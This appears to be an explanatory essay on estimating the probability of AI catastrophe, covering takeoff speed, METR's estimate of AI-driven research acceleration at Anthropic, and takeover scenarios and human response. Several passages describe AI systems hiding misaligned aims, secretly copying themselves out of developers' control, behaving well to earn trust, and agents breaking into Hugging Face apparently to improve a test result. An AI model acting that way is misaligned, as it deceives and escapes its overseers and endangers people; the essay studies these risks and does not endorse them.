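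Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Their answer works only if that compute falls fast enough. Suppose labor and experiments matter equally, and s would be 1.2 if both doubled each time software efficiency doubled. If the number of useful experiments never rose, s would effectively be 0.6 and progress would fade. If experiments increased two-thirds as fast as labor, measured in doublings, s would be exactly 1. So a lot depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones, running more small experiments will not help much.

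Training also slows progress, because developers need months to train a new model from scratch. They could use better algorithms to shorten training instead of improving the model. If efficiency doubles, for example, they can train an equally good model in two months instead of four. The time needed for training is probably stronger evidence against the most extreme takeoffs, in which AI improves enormously within days, than against a takeoff of a year.

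Progress could also start fast and then slow down. An algorithm cannot get better forever, so s should fall as software approaches its limits. If those limits are only a few doublings away, an s of 2 at the start would make little difference.

Even so, superintelligence might not require a much better model. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 paper by Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, Marcus Hutter and colleagues, considers what would happen if AI stayed at human level but the number of copies kept growing. As 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026) explains, a thousand copies growing tenfold a year would reach 100 million in five years, and together they might count as a superintelligence. The paper also lists six obstacles. A hundred million researchers would duplicate much of one another's work and need a huge supply of computing power, so this route fits a takeoff over years better than one over months.

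### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence so far on the research loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data.

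Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the same data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the overall pace has doubled, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

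The result surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Outsiders could easily have missed the change because it is much clearer in the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models.

Doubling the overall pace of AI progress probably required a much larger speedup in research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much larger. Progress comes from both software and computing power, and computing power was not growing any faster than before. If each normally contributes half, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2). Cotra uses a range of two to three. Software progress depends on labor and experiments, and if these matter equally, the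 gain in labor has to be the square of the gain in software, or four to nine times. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra guesses that Anthropic's researchers now work as if they had ten days for every one that passes.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain, which fits well. But METR had warned in its review of the February risk report that such surveys are poor evidence, partly because people struggle to judge their own speed-up. Controlled trials of developers would be better, but METR (2026) found in February that its own trial method had become unreliable. Cotra's figure also depends on assuming that labor and experiments matter equally. If software progress is 2.5 times as fast, the gain in labor is about fourfold when labor accounts for two-thirds of research and about sixteenfold when it accounts for one-third.

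Cotra treats the tenfold gain as a sign of how powerful AI already is, and says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But the gain also supports the case for slower improvement, because if researchers really are ten times as fast, that made the models improve only twice as fast. On Cotra's assumptions, with software and chips contributing equally, even a hundredfold gain in labor would make overall progress only about 5.5 times as fast, and that figure doesn't account for new ideas getting harder to find.

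METR's result also doesn't show whether s is above one. Giving researchers much better tools speeds up progress either way, but the pace keeps rising on its own only if s is above one. A year of data is too little to tell whether it will, particularly since Anthropic's supply of chips was also growing. A better sign of a fast takeoff would be a second doubling of the pace in 2027 without faster growth in computing power.

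New techniques can also speed up progress without AI doing more of the research. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability began to rise faster around the time developers released the first reasoning models in 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. Both groups warn that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is hard to check.

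*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears on the slow case, but readers can't check it. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. It also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". The loop in the table, where AI does all the research, has therefore not begun.

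Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI was speeding up its research differed. In August it told the public that the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

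### What Google DeepMind reported

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own research in October 2026, when *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on a new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI had automated some of the work, but humans were still involved. However, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the share of code changes done mostly by AI (roughly three-quarters of the work or more) rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. About 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

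As the bottleneck argument predicts, the safety report found no significant speed-up in research as a whole, even though the share of code changes in which AI did most of the work roughly doubled in five months.

In a November 29 interview, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. The company had released four Gemini 4 models in the previous seven weeks.

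Both statements may be true, even though they sound contradictory. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab could need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at its usual rate. AI would then be a major factor in its progress without making that progress faster. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing the weeks after the safety report, or using "major" loosely. An executive who has just launched several products has reason to emphasize momentum, and a company has reason to emphasize in a safety report that nothing alarming has happened. The report is better evidence about acceleration because it addressed that question directly, but both statements come from the company.

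Anthropic and DeepMind may really be progressing differently. Anthropic could have better AI researchers or be using them more effectively. But METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is as low as 1.1 under some analyses, and DeepMind could easily miss a speed-up that small, so the gap between the two companies could be modest.

### Why takeoff speed changes the risk

A slower takeoff gives developers more chances to correct mistakes. If a developer needs six months to find a serious alignment fault, fix it and test the fix, a ten-year takeoff leaves time for 20 such rounds and a one-year takeoff leaves time for two. If AGI starts with a 60% chance of being misaligned and each round removes a tenth of the remaining risk, the chance falls to 49% after two rounds and 7% after 20.

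AI might speed up the corrections as well. If AI made each round ten times as fast, a one-year takeoff would also leave time for 20 rounds. But some safety work is hard to speed up. Observing how a model behaves over several weeks of real use takes several weeks, however fast the researchers are. Extra rounds also help only with faults that people can see.

Speed also affects whether one AI could gain a decisive lead. Suppose the leading company is six months ahead of its closest rival, and AI capability doubles every six months. Capability here is measured by the computing power that older methods would need to match the AI. The leader's AI is then twice as capable as the rival's. If the leader's progress becomes ten times as fast while the rival's stays the same, the leader's AI will double in capability ten times in the next six months and the rival's once, making the leader's about a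 thousand times as capable. If the leader's AI is misaligned, there may be no other AI strong enough to stop it.

In a slow takeoff, several companies would probably have AI of similar strength, and people could use some systems to check others. These checks would fail if the systems had the same faults or cooperated with each other. A slow takeoff would also give more companies and governments time to build dangerous AI, and any of them might be careless. It is probably still safer than a fast takeoff, because people would have more warning and would depend less on the first developer getting everything right.

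Takeoff speed can therefore affect two parts of r, the chance that AI is misaligned and the chance that it takes control. In the earlier example, Ana put these at 60% and 70%, which made her r about 40%. Suppose those are her figures for a fast takeoff and she would halve both for a slow one, making her r about 10%. If she thought fast and slow takeoffs equally likely, her overall r would be about 25%. Good evidence about takeoff speed could then move it well toward 40% or 10%, even if she learned nothing new about how hard alignment is.

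## Whether a takeover would succeed and how long it would take

To control the world, a misaligned superintelligence would need not only intelligence but also power over computers, factories, armies and people. Humans hold nearly all of that power today. The chance that the superintelligence would get enough of it is the second factor in the conditional risk, r. Ana put this chance at 70% and Chloe put it at 21%.

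Whether a takeover would succeed is a separate question from how long it would take. A fast attempt could fail, and a slow one could succeed because nobody treats it as a takeover attempt.

### When a takeover starts and ends

Takeover duration is the time from when AI becomes capable of taking control to when humans irreversibly lose it. People often measure between other events, so their figures can differ even when they expect the same things to happen. Suppose an AI becomes capable of taking control in 2030 and first acts against people in 2031, when it secretly copies itself to outside computers. By 2034 it makes all the decisions that matter, but until 2040 people could still take back control with enormous effort.

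| Start | Years until loss of control (2034) | Years until the last chance to reverse it (2040) |
|---|---|---|
| First capability (2030) | 4 | 10 |
| First hostile act (2031) | 3 | 9 |

One person could honestly say that this takeover lasts three years, and another that it lasts ten.

The dates would also be hard to determine. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Scribner cites, found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. These abilities improve by degrees, and how good an AI must be at them depends on how well people defend themselves, so the date of first capability could pass without anyone noticing.

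Hostile acts by AI systems are easier to see than to interpret. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 acted against its owners, but they seem to have been trying to get a better test result, not lasting control.

Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, warns in *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that there might be no "clear, dramatic moment" when people lose the ability to decide their future. He describes three ways this could happen. Organizations could automate people out of decisions, AI systems could in effect become members of the groups that decide, or AI could choose which options people see. In the third case, humans would still cast every vote but would never learn which options the AI had left out.

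Boudreaux thinks a loss of human power to AI could become irreversible because the AI would have to agree to give the power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions would be slow and expensive. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends that organizations assess whether they could still restore human decision-making. This would give at least some idea of how close they are to their last chance to do so.

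The last chance to stop an AI could also come before people visibly lose control. If an AI had hidden copies of itself where nobody could find them, governments and companies might run normally for years after it was too late to stop it, even though the takeover would already be complete by the definition above.

The delay in the earlier formula runs from AGI's arrival to the completed catastrophe, and the takeover is only part of it. The delay also includes any years in which AI exists but is too weak or too well guarded to take over and, if the catastrophe is extinction, the time until the last people die. Ben's 400 years could consist of 390 years of successful supervision and a ten-year takeover.

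### A sudden loss and a three-year one

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI called Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. During one long run on difficult problems, Sable works out that its aims differ from its developers' and that it should hide this. It later gets copies of itself out of the company's control, acquires money and finds people to work for it. It then causes a pandemic that leaves the survivors dependent on AI.

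In this story, which people usually call a sudden takeover, humans suddenly lose any realistic chance of winning before they know there is a contest, but the visible events take much longer than a night. The two authors offer the story only as an illustration. They compare the situation to playing chess against a far stronger opponent, where you can predict who will win but not the moves.

The comparison with chess assumes that a large enough advantage in intelligence makes up for starting with almost no resources. In chess both players start with the same pieces. A grandmaster who began with only a king and a few pawns could lose to a decent amateur, and an AI inside a company's data center might be at a similar disadvantage. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the gap between a superintelligence and humanity is much larger than the gap between two human players, and that the AI may find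 ways to act that nobody knew were possible. Neither side can test its claim on anything like a superintelligence.

The takeover in *AI 2027* happens mostly in public. Late in 2027, staff at the leading American AI company find evidence that their best model is misaligned. The scenario then has two endings. In one, the people in charge slow down, and humans keep control. In the other, they fear losing the race with China and keep using the model, which designs a successor that is loyal to the model rather than to them. Governments give the successor more and more authority because its advice is excellent, and it directs a rapid build-up of robots and factories. In 2030, once the robots can run the economy without people, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

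Less than three years pass between the first strong evidence of misalignment and the deaths. This timeline depends on a takeoff of about a year and on leaders handing over power despite having reason to be suspicious. Judging by the two endings, people had a real chance to prevent the outcome in 2027 but probably had none by 2029, although the AI had not yet attacked anyone.

### Slower routes

Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a failure in two parts. In the first, people use AI to pursue goals they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes or more wealth on paper. These goals only roughly match what people want, and the mismatch grows as AI gets better at achieving them. For example, police could cut reported crime by discouraging reports. People find it increasingly hard to see what is going wrong or to change direction.

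In the second part, some AI systems seek influence because systems that did so happened to perform well in training. They cooperate as long as that helps them gain influence. Then a war, a cyberattack or some other shock disrupts society, many of the systems stop cooperating at about the same time, and people can't recover. Christiano gives no dates. His scenario has a long build-up and a potentially very quick end, so it isn't useful to label it "slow" or "fast".

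In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that doesn't require any AI to rebel. They argue that societies treat people fairly well today because companies and governments need them. Companies need people as workers, who receive about 60% of US national income, and as consumers, who account for about 70% of spending. Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

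If AI did nearly all the work, companies and governments would lose these reasons to look after people. A company that kept humans in charge of its decisions would be slower and more expensive than its rivals, and a country that did the same could fall behind militarily. Obvious remedies, such as taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, could also backfire, because citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed them.

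Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have almost no say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run businesses can pay more for the same resources. Kulveit and colleagues argue that absolute disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction.

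The paper gives no duration for gradual disempowerment, though many readers think of it as taking decades. It quotes a 2024 forecast by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Critch saw a 50% chance, on top of other AI risks, that people would gradually hand control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction. He put 40 of those 50 percentage points on a handover between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050. The time between the two events could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to 20 years.

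A gradual process can therefore finish early. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* quotes a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* who expected AI to surpass human intelligence "across the board in roughly five years" without a change of course. He thought extinction might follow, quickly or gradually, and could be more likely than not.

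In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) doubts that a gradual decline would stay gradual. He argues that these scenarios contain plenty of feedback that worsens the decline but none that restrains it. People who lose their jobs and influence might organize, and political conflict could slow the process, reverse it or produce a sudden break. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance but expect AI surveillance and automated security forces to make protest less effective. Their argument is stronger for a late stage, when those forces exist, than for the years when governments still need human police and soldiers.

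Even without resistance, a gradual loss of control could end abruptly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) calls this process non-linear because many small disruptions can weaken a society until a single critical event causes a catastrophe. Christiano's scenario ends in a similar way.

### Who intends the deaths

All four scenarios can end with most people dead, but for different reasons. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts omnicides, events that kill all or almost all humans, by who, if anyone, intends the killing. The first class is unintentional omnicide. The others are, in order, omnicide intended by a state, by an institution such as a company, by an individual or small group, and by an AI. A scenario that fits several classes goes into the earliest one.

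| Scenario | Whose intention | Duration | How people lose control | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Nobody's | None given | Institutions stop needing people | Competition punishes those who keep humans in charge |
| *What failure looks like* | Nobody's at first, perhaps an AI's at the end | None given, but a long build-up and a quick end | AI pursues measurable goals, then many systems fail together | People cannot correct the goals, and many systems share a fault |
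| *AI 2027* | An AI's | Under three years from evidence of misalignment to extinction | Leaders hand over authority during a race | Very fast takeoff, and leaders who take the risk |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | An AI's | Humans lose any real chance early on, and deaths come later | AI escapes and acts in secret | Superior intelligence outweighs a lack of resources |

The last row could arguably move to the top class. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI might kill people simply because it is using the planet for something else, as builders destroy an anthill without having anything against ants.

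The table's order has little to do with speed. In Critch and Tsimerman's example of unintentional omnicide, companies start using chatbots for most business correspondence in 2026, and by 2030 robots do most of the world's work. Farmland becomes more valuable for solar panels than for crops, and most people starve within a few years of the world giving up agriculture. People lose most of their economic and political power within a few years, even though nobody in the story wants anyone to die.

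The classification is more useful for working out what might prevent a catastrophe. An AI that always did what its owner wanted would remove the last class, except for AI that someone designed to kill. It would do little about two of the other classes, war between automated armies and terrorist groups using AI. It also might not stop gradual disempowerment, because each company's AI could serve the company perfectly while people as a whole lost their influence.

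The classification covers only mass killing, so it excludes takeovers in which most people survive. It also excludes extinction through falling birth rates, which Critch and Tsimerman consider less urgent because it would be less abrupt.

### Whether intelligence turns into power slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI would gain power quickly, however capable it became. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing new AI methods, turning them into useful products, and changing how people and organizations work. The last step is usually the slowest. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize work to suit electric motors.

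Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. A brilliant adviser with no budget, staff or authority has little power. They expect organizations to trust AI with important decisions only after it has worked reliably on less important ones, especially where mistakes could kill people. An AI would then have to earn trust in many stages, and people could catch problems at each one.

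One objection is that a misaligned AI could behave well in each role it is given. Its good record would then earn it roles with more responsibility, where it could do more harm. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this kind of deception as an engineering problem that developers can find and fix, so this part of the dispute depends on whether tests can expose a capable AI that is hiding its aims.

A more direct reply is that a hostile AI would not have to wait for anyone to adopt it. It could break into computers, steal money, and hire people who don't know who they are working for. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no permission to access its systems. An AI might also need only a few organizations to adopt it willingly, such as an AI developer and an army. Judging by Google DeepMind's figures, AI developers adopt AI very quickly.

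This reply works well for anything an AI can do through a computer, but less well for mining, construction and manufacturing, where even a brilliant plan needs machines and materials. If an AI needed a billion robots to run an economy without humans and started with a million, it would have to double the number ten times. That would take ten years at one doubling a year, or two and a half years at one every three months. An AI that killed everyone before it had enough robots would lose the people who keep its power stations running.

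That limit applies mainly to extinction, because an AI could take control long before it could do without human workers. Dictators rule countries while relying on other people to grow their food. The AI would need people to obey it, which they might do out of fear, for their own benefit, or without realizing it.

People could also lose control simply because AI is too fast for them. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* describes a world in which important events happen so quickly that human choices hardly affect them. A trading firm whose AI makes thousands of decisions a second can't ask a manager about each one. The page also gives the counterarguments that AI may help people take part in decisions more quickly and that progress in AI may not make the rest of the world change very fast.

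Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest against takeovers in which society hands over power through normal channels within a year or two. It is weaker against takeovers by theft or deception, and weaker still if competition makes organizations adopt AI before they trust it. Many past technologies were adopted slowly, but none of them could try to speed up its own adoption.

### More than one attempt

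A failed takeover attempt may be followed by others. If AI systems make ten independent attempts and each has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If people improve their defenses after every failure, so that each attempt is half as likely to succeed as the one before, that chance falls to about 10%.

Someone who thinks any single takeover attempt would probably fail can still think an eventual takeover is quite likely, because there may be many attempts. Companies run many copies of each model and release new models every few months. But copies of one model are likely to fail for the same reasons, so a thousand attempts by them may be little more likely to succeed than one.

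### Whether killing everyone would be hard

In 2025, a RAND team published a report on whether an AI could kill every human, leaving aside whether it would have that goal. The report's first author, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer, summarized it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are so numerous, adaptable and widely scattered.

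Vermeer's team considered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Nuclear war would be cataclysmic but would probably leave survivors. An AI could in principle kill everyone by deliberately causing a pandemic or climate change, though it would face immense obstacles. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. Vermeer concludes that causing human extinction would be very hard but not impossible, and that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident.

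According to Scientific American, to succeed an AI would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer thinks developers could plausibly create an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps without meaning to.

The finding about accidents applies only to the three hazards that the team examined, and none of them resembles a world in which people starve because machines use the farmland. Critch and Tsimerman's unintentional omnicide is an accident only in that nobody wants the deaths, since many companies and AI systems are deliberately doing the things that cause them.

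*Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that the RAND report tests the wrong thing. Conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's nine million or so inhabitants. If an AI could take control by killing a similarly small share of people, it would have plenty of time to kill the rest by whatever means it liked.

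The Dutch example makes conquest look easier than it is, because the figure leaves out everyone who died in the ground fighting before the surrender. Germany also already had a large army in the country. The conquest lasted only five years, until Allied armies ended the occupation. Foreign armies might also defeat an AI that took over one country, but there would be none left to do so if it took over every country.

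Still, the reply is right that the two questions are different. Once an AI is in charge, three of the four requirements in the RAND study become much easier to meet, because the AI already controls the physical systems, has less to hide, and can build whatever it needs to keep operating without people. The remaining requirement is that it aims to kill everyone.

Suppose someone sees a 1% chance that AI kills everyone without first taking control, a 20% chance that it takes control, and a 50% chance that everyone dies if it does. Their probability of extinction from AI is 1% plus half of 20%, or 11%. If the RAND report convinced them that AI couldn't kill everyone without first taking control, the total would fall only to 10%. If they were instead convinced that AI could never take control, it would fall to 1%.

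### Whether an AI in control would spare people

An AI that no longer needed humans might still have two reasons to kill them: to use their land, energy and materials for something else, and to stop them from building a rival AI. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, since an AI powerful enough to kill everyone could probably stop them from building a rival without killing them.

The best argument that people would survive a takeover is that a powerful AI would give up almost nothing by sparing them. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that could collect the rest would have to care about humans only very slightly to leave Earth its share. Christiano's hope that many people would survive rests largely on this kind of reasoning.

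Yudkowsky answered the argument in 2024 by comparing the AI to a billionaire with a fortune of about $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is about $77, but you can't get $77 from him just by pointing out how little it is to him. An AI that could keep people alive at little loss to itself would do so only if it had at least some wish to, and Yudkowsky expects it to have none.

The disagreement is about what AI will want, not about how much sunlight it would give up by sparing humans. A model trained on human writing may well pick up some concern for humans, as many people have for animals they don't need. But concern for animals has not stopped people from destroying habitats or running factory farms. An AI might also care about something that only resembles human welfare, and keep people in conditions they would hate.

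Survival could also be temporary. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of omnicide by AI, a war over whether to accept AI rule kills much of humanity. A few years after the takeover, the survivors are living pleasant lives under the AI systems that won, and an observer would conclude that the AI had spared humanity. But the AI systems are building enough robots to manage without human labor, and they then use the living world, including people, as raw material.

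Lasting human survival would lower the probability of extinction, but not necessarily that of existential catastrophe. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count permanent disempowerment as an existential risk, so by their definition a comfortable life under permanent AI rule is still a catastrophe. Someone who mainly cares whether people live and are happy could reasonably disagree, and would give a lower P(doom) while expecting the same outcome.

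### What a long takeover does to the risk

As in Ben's example, a delay can push a catastrophe past a deadline such as 2100 without making it any less likely. For instance, a takeover that begins in 2060 and lasts 50 years would end in 2110, so it wouldn't count toward the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

A long takeover reduces the eventual risk only if people use the time to stop it. The table shows the chance that a takeover succeeds, given different yearly chances that people stop it permanently.

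| Chance per year of stopping it | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 95% | 61% | 13% |
| 5% | 77% | 8% | Under 0.01% |
| 5% in the first year, halving every ten years | 80% | 48% | 47% |

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect something like the third row or better, because they think slow change gives people repeated chances to keep AI under control. A reader who accepts their evidence about slow adoption but doubts that people would use those chances is closer to the top row. For that reader, the evidence is a reason to lower the estimate for 2100 but not the estimate of the eventual risk.

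The last row is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues expect, which is that people will lose economic, political and cultural influence together, with each loss making the others harder to reverse. Boudreaux gives similar reasons in an interview with RAND, such as people losing the skills they would need to take back control. If the chance of stopping a takeover shrinks in this way, the first five years lower its chance of success by 20 percentage points, while the last 150 years of a 200-year takeover lower it by only about one point.

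## Whether people would notice and respond in time

To stop a takeover, people have to notice the danger, agree on what it means and act while they still can. An unconditional probability of catastrophe therefore depends on a forecast of what governments, companies and the public will do, even if the forecaster never states it.

A forecast of how people will respond can make a large difference to an estimate of catastrophe. Christiano put the chance of a takeover by AI that humans built at 15%, but at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent one, so he expected human effort to remove roughly 70% of the risk. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues more generally in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, so building it is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

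### Two people with the same number

Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if people fail to respond effectively. Then

P(catastrophe) = P(no effective response) × P(catastrophe | no effective response).

David thinks AI is deadly by default but expects people to deal with it. Elena expects people to do little but thinks AI would probably turn out fine anyway.

| | David | Elena |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without an effective response | 95% | 30% |
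| Chance of no effective response | 30% | 95% |
| Overall risk | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| Overall risk if a response becomes 10 points more likely | 19% | 25.5% |
| Overall risk if a response becomes impossible | 95% | 30% |

David and Elena would give the same answer in a survey, but they disagree about almost all the assumptions behind it. A law that made an effective response 10 percentage points more likely would lower David's estimate three times as much as Elena's, so he should be willing to accept a much more expensive law than she would. News that governments were certain to do nothing would alarm David but hardly affect Elena.

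In the table, an effective response removes all the risk. If it left a 5% risk instead, David's total would rise to 32%, while Elena's would barely change because she doesn't expect a response.

### Yudkowsky's objection to P(doom)

Yudkowsky, whom many people associate with P(doom), considers the question unhelpful and wishes people would stop asking it. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. David might say a worldwide halt that governments enforce by treaty, and Elena might say compulsory safety tests, a disagreement that can't be seen from "28.5%".

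Yudkowsky's question is hard to answer because it doesn't specify who would carry out the policy, and several policies might work only in combination. No policy can guarantee survival, so people would need to know whether a remaining risk of 1% or 10% counts as preventing extinction. Someone may also have a useful opinion about how dangerous AI is without having one about treaties.

Another proposal is to keep using probabilities but give two of them, the risk of catastrophe if nobody intervenes effectively and the chance that somebody does. Some pessimists put the first above 95% but are much less sure about the second, which requires predicting human behavior on a global scale.

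People estimating the risk of catastrophe without an effective response would do better to specify what people do and leave the result open, for example by estimating the risk if no government limits the training of the most capable models before 2035. If an "ineffective" response simply means one that failed to prevent a catastrophe, the risk is 100% by definition. Specifying "no effort at all" avoids this problem, but nobody expects that to happen, since companies would fix some dangerous faults just to make a better product. Asking about superintelligence that developers build soon with today's methods is more concrete, but the methods will probably have changed by then, and readers could easily mistake the answer for a forecast of what will happen.

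### How a slow takeover could give people time

The main reason to expect a good response is that AI would probably cause visible harm before it could cause irreversible harm. The longer a takeover lasts, the more likely people are to get a warning, and the more time they have to act on it. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some forecasters in the LEAP survey expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

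A warning helps more if people can respond quickly. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year of a serious warning, and people always respond to the first one with measures that work. The table shows the chance that the measures are in place before the takeover is complete.

| Takeover lasts | Response takes six months | Response takes three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 28% | 0% |
| 4 years | 54% | 20% |
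| 10 years | 88% | 79% |

A company might change its own practices in six months, but new laws usually take longer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He notes that AI could hardly program four years earlier and now does most of the programming at the leading AI companies. If a takeover might take only two years, governments would need to prepare their response before the warning came.

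LEAP's median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, UK or EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 75% chance by 2034. Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed out that Anthropic had already voluntarily held back its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to act. Those who expected a later one argued that governments have less reason to step in when companies restrain themselves.

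Governments can act quickly when they want to. On June 12, 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. But it used an export-control directive, which suggests it was more worried about who could use the models than about losing control of them.

### Why people might not act on a warning

A warning may be ambiguous. LEAP's forecasters thought a major AI accident would most likely come from errors in critical infrastructure or from a cyberattack. If faulty AI caused a long power cut, governments might demand better testing of software in power stations, which would do little about AI that hides its aims. The AI systems that cause visible accidents may be the less capable ones, since a system able to take over would have reason to avoid attention until it was ready. After an accident, developers could say,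 often truthfully, that they had fixed the fault in the next version.

Competition can also put a cautious company at a disadvantage. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei describing a race in which leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose two equally advanced companies agree that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if both race, 17% if only one slows down and 5% if both do. A company that slows down alone falls behind and reduces the risk by 3 percentage points. If both slow down, the risk falls by 15 percentage points and neither falls behind the other. A company that considers itself the more careful of the two may even believe that slowing down alone would raise the risk.

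An agreement would solve this problem, but it is hard for companies to make one themselves. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the main criticisms, which are that the signatories wanted rules favoring their own companies, were naive about China, and could in theory stop the work themselves.

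The last criticism has some merit, but it ignores the difference between slowing down alone and slowing down together. The suspicion about motives is harder to dismiss. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed a slowdown.

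Boudreaux warns that if change is gradual, there may never be a clear moment to act. If people lost 3% of their remaining influence each year, no single year would look like an emergency, but half of their influence would be gone after 23 years. Governments did act against smoking without any single disaster to prompt them, though it took decades. They still had the power to act by then, which might not be true after a gradual loss of control to AI.

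### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face that lasted several days, which was something close to a warning shot. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, and Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the incident caught its officials unaware. This suggests that people may not notice danger in time, because a developer can usually see best what its own agents are doing.

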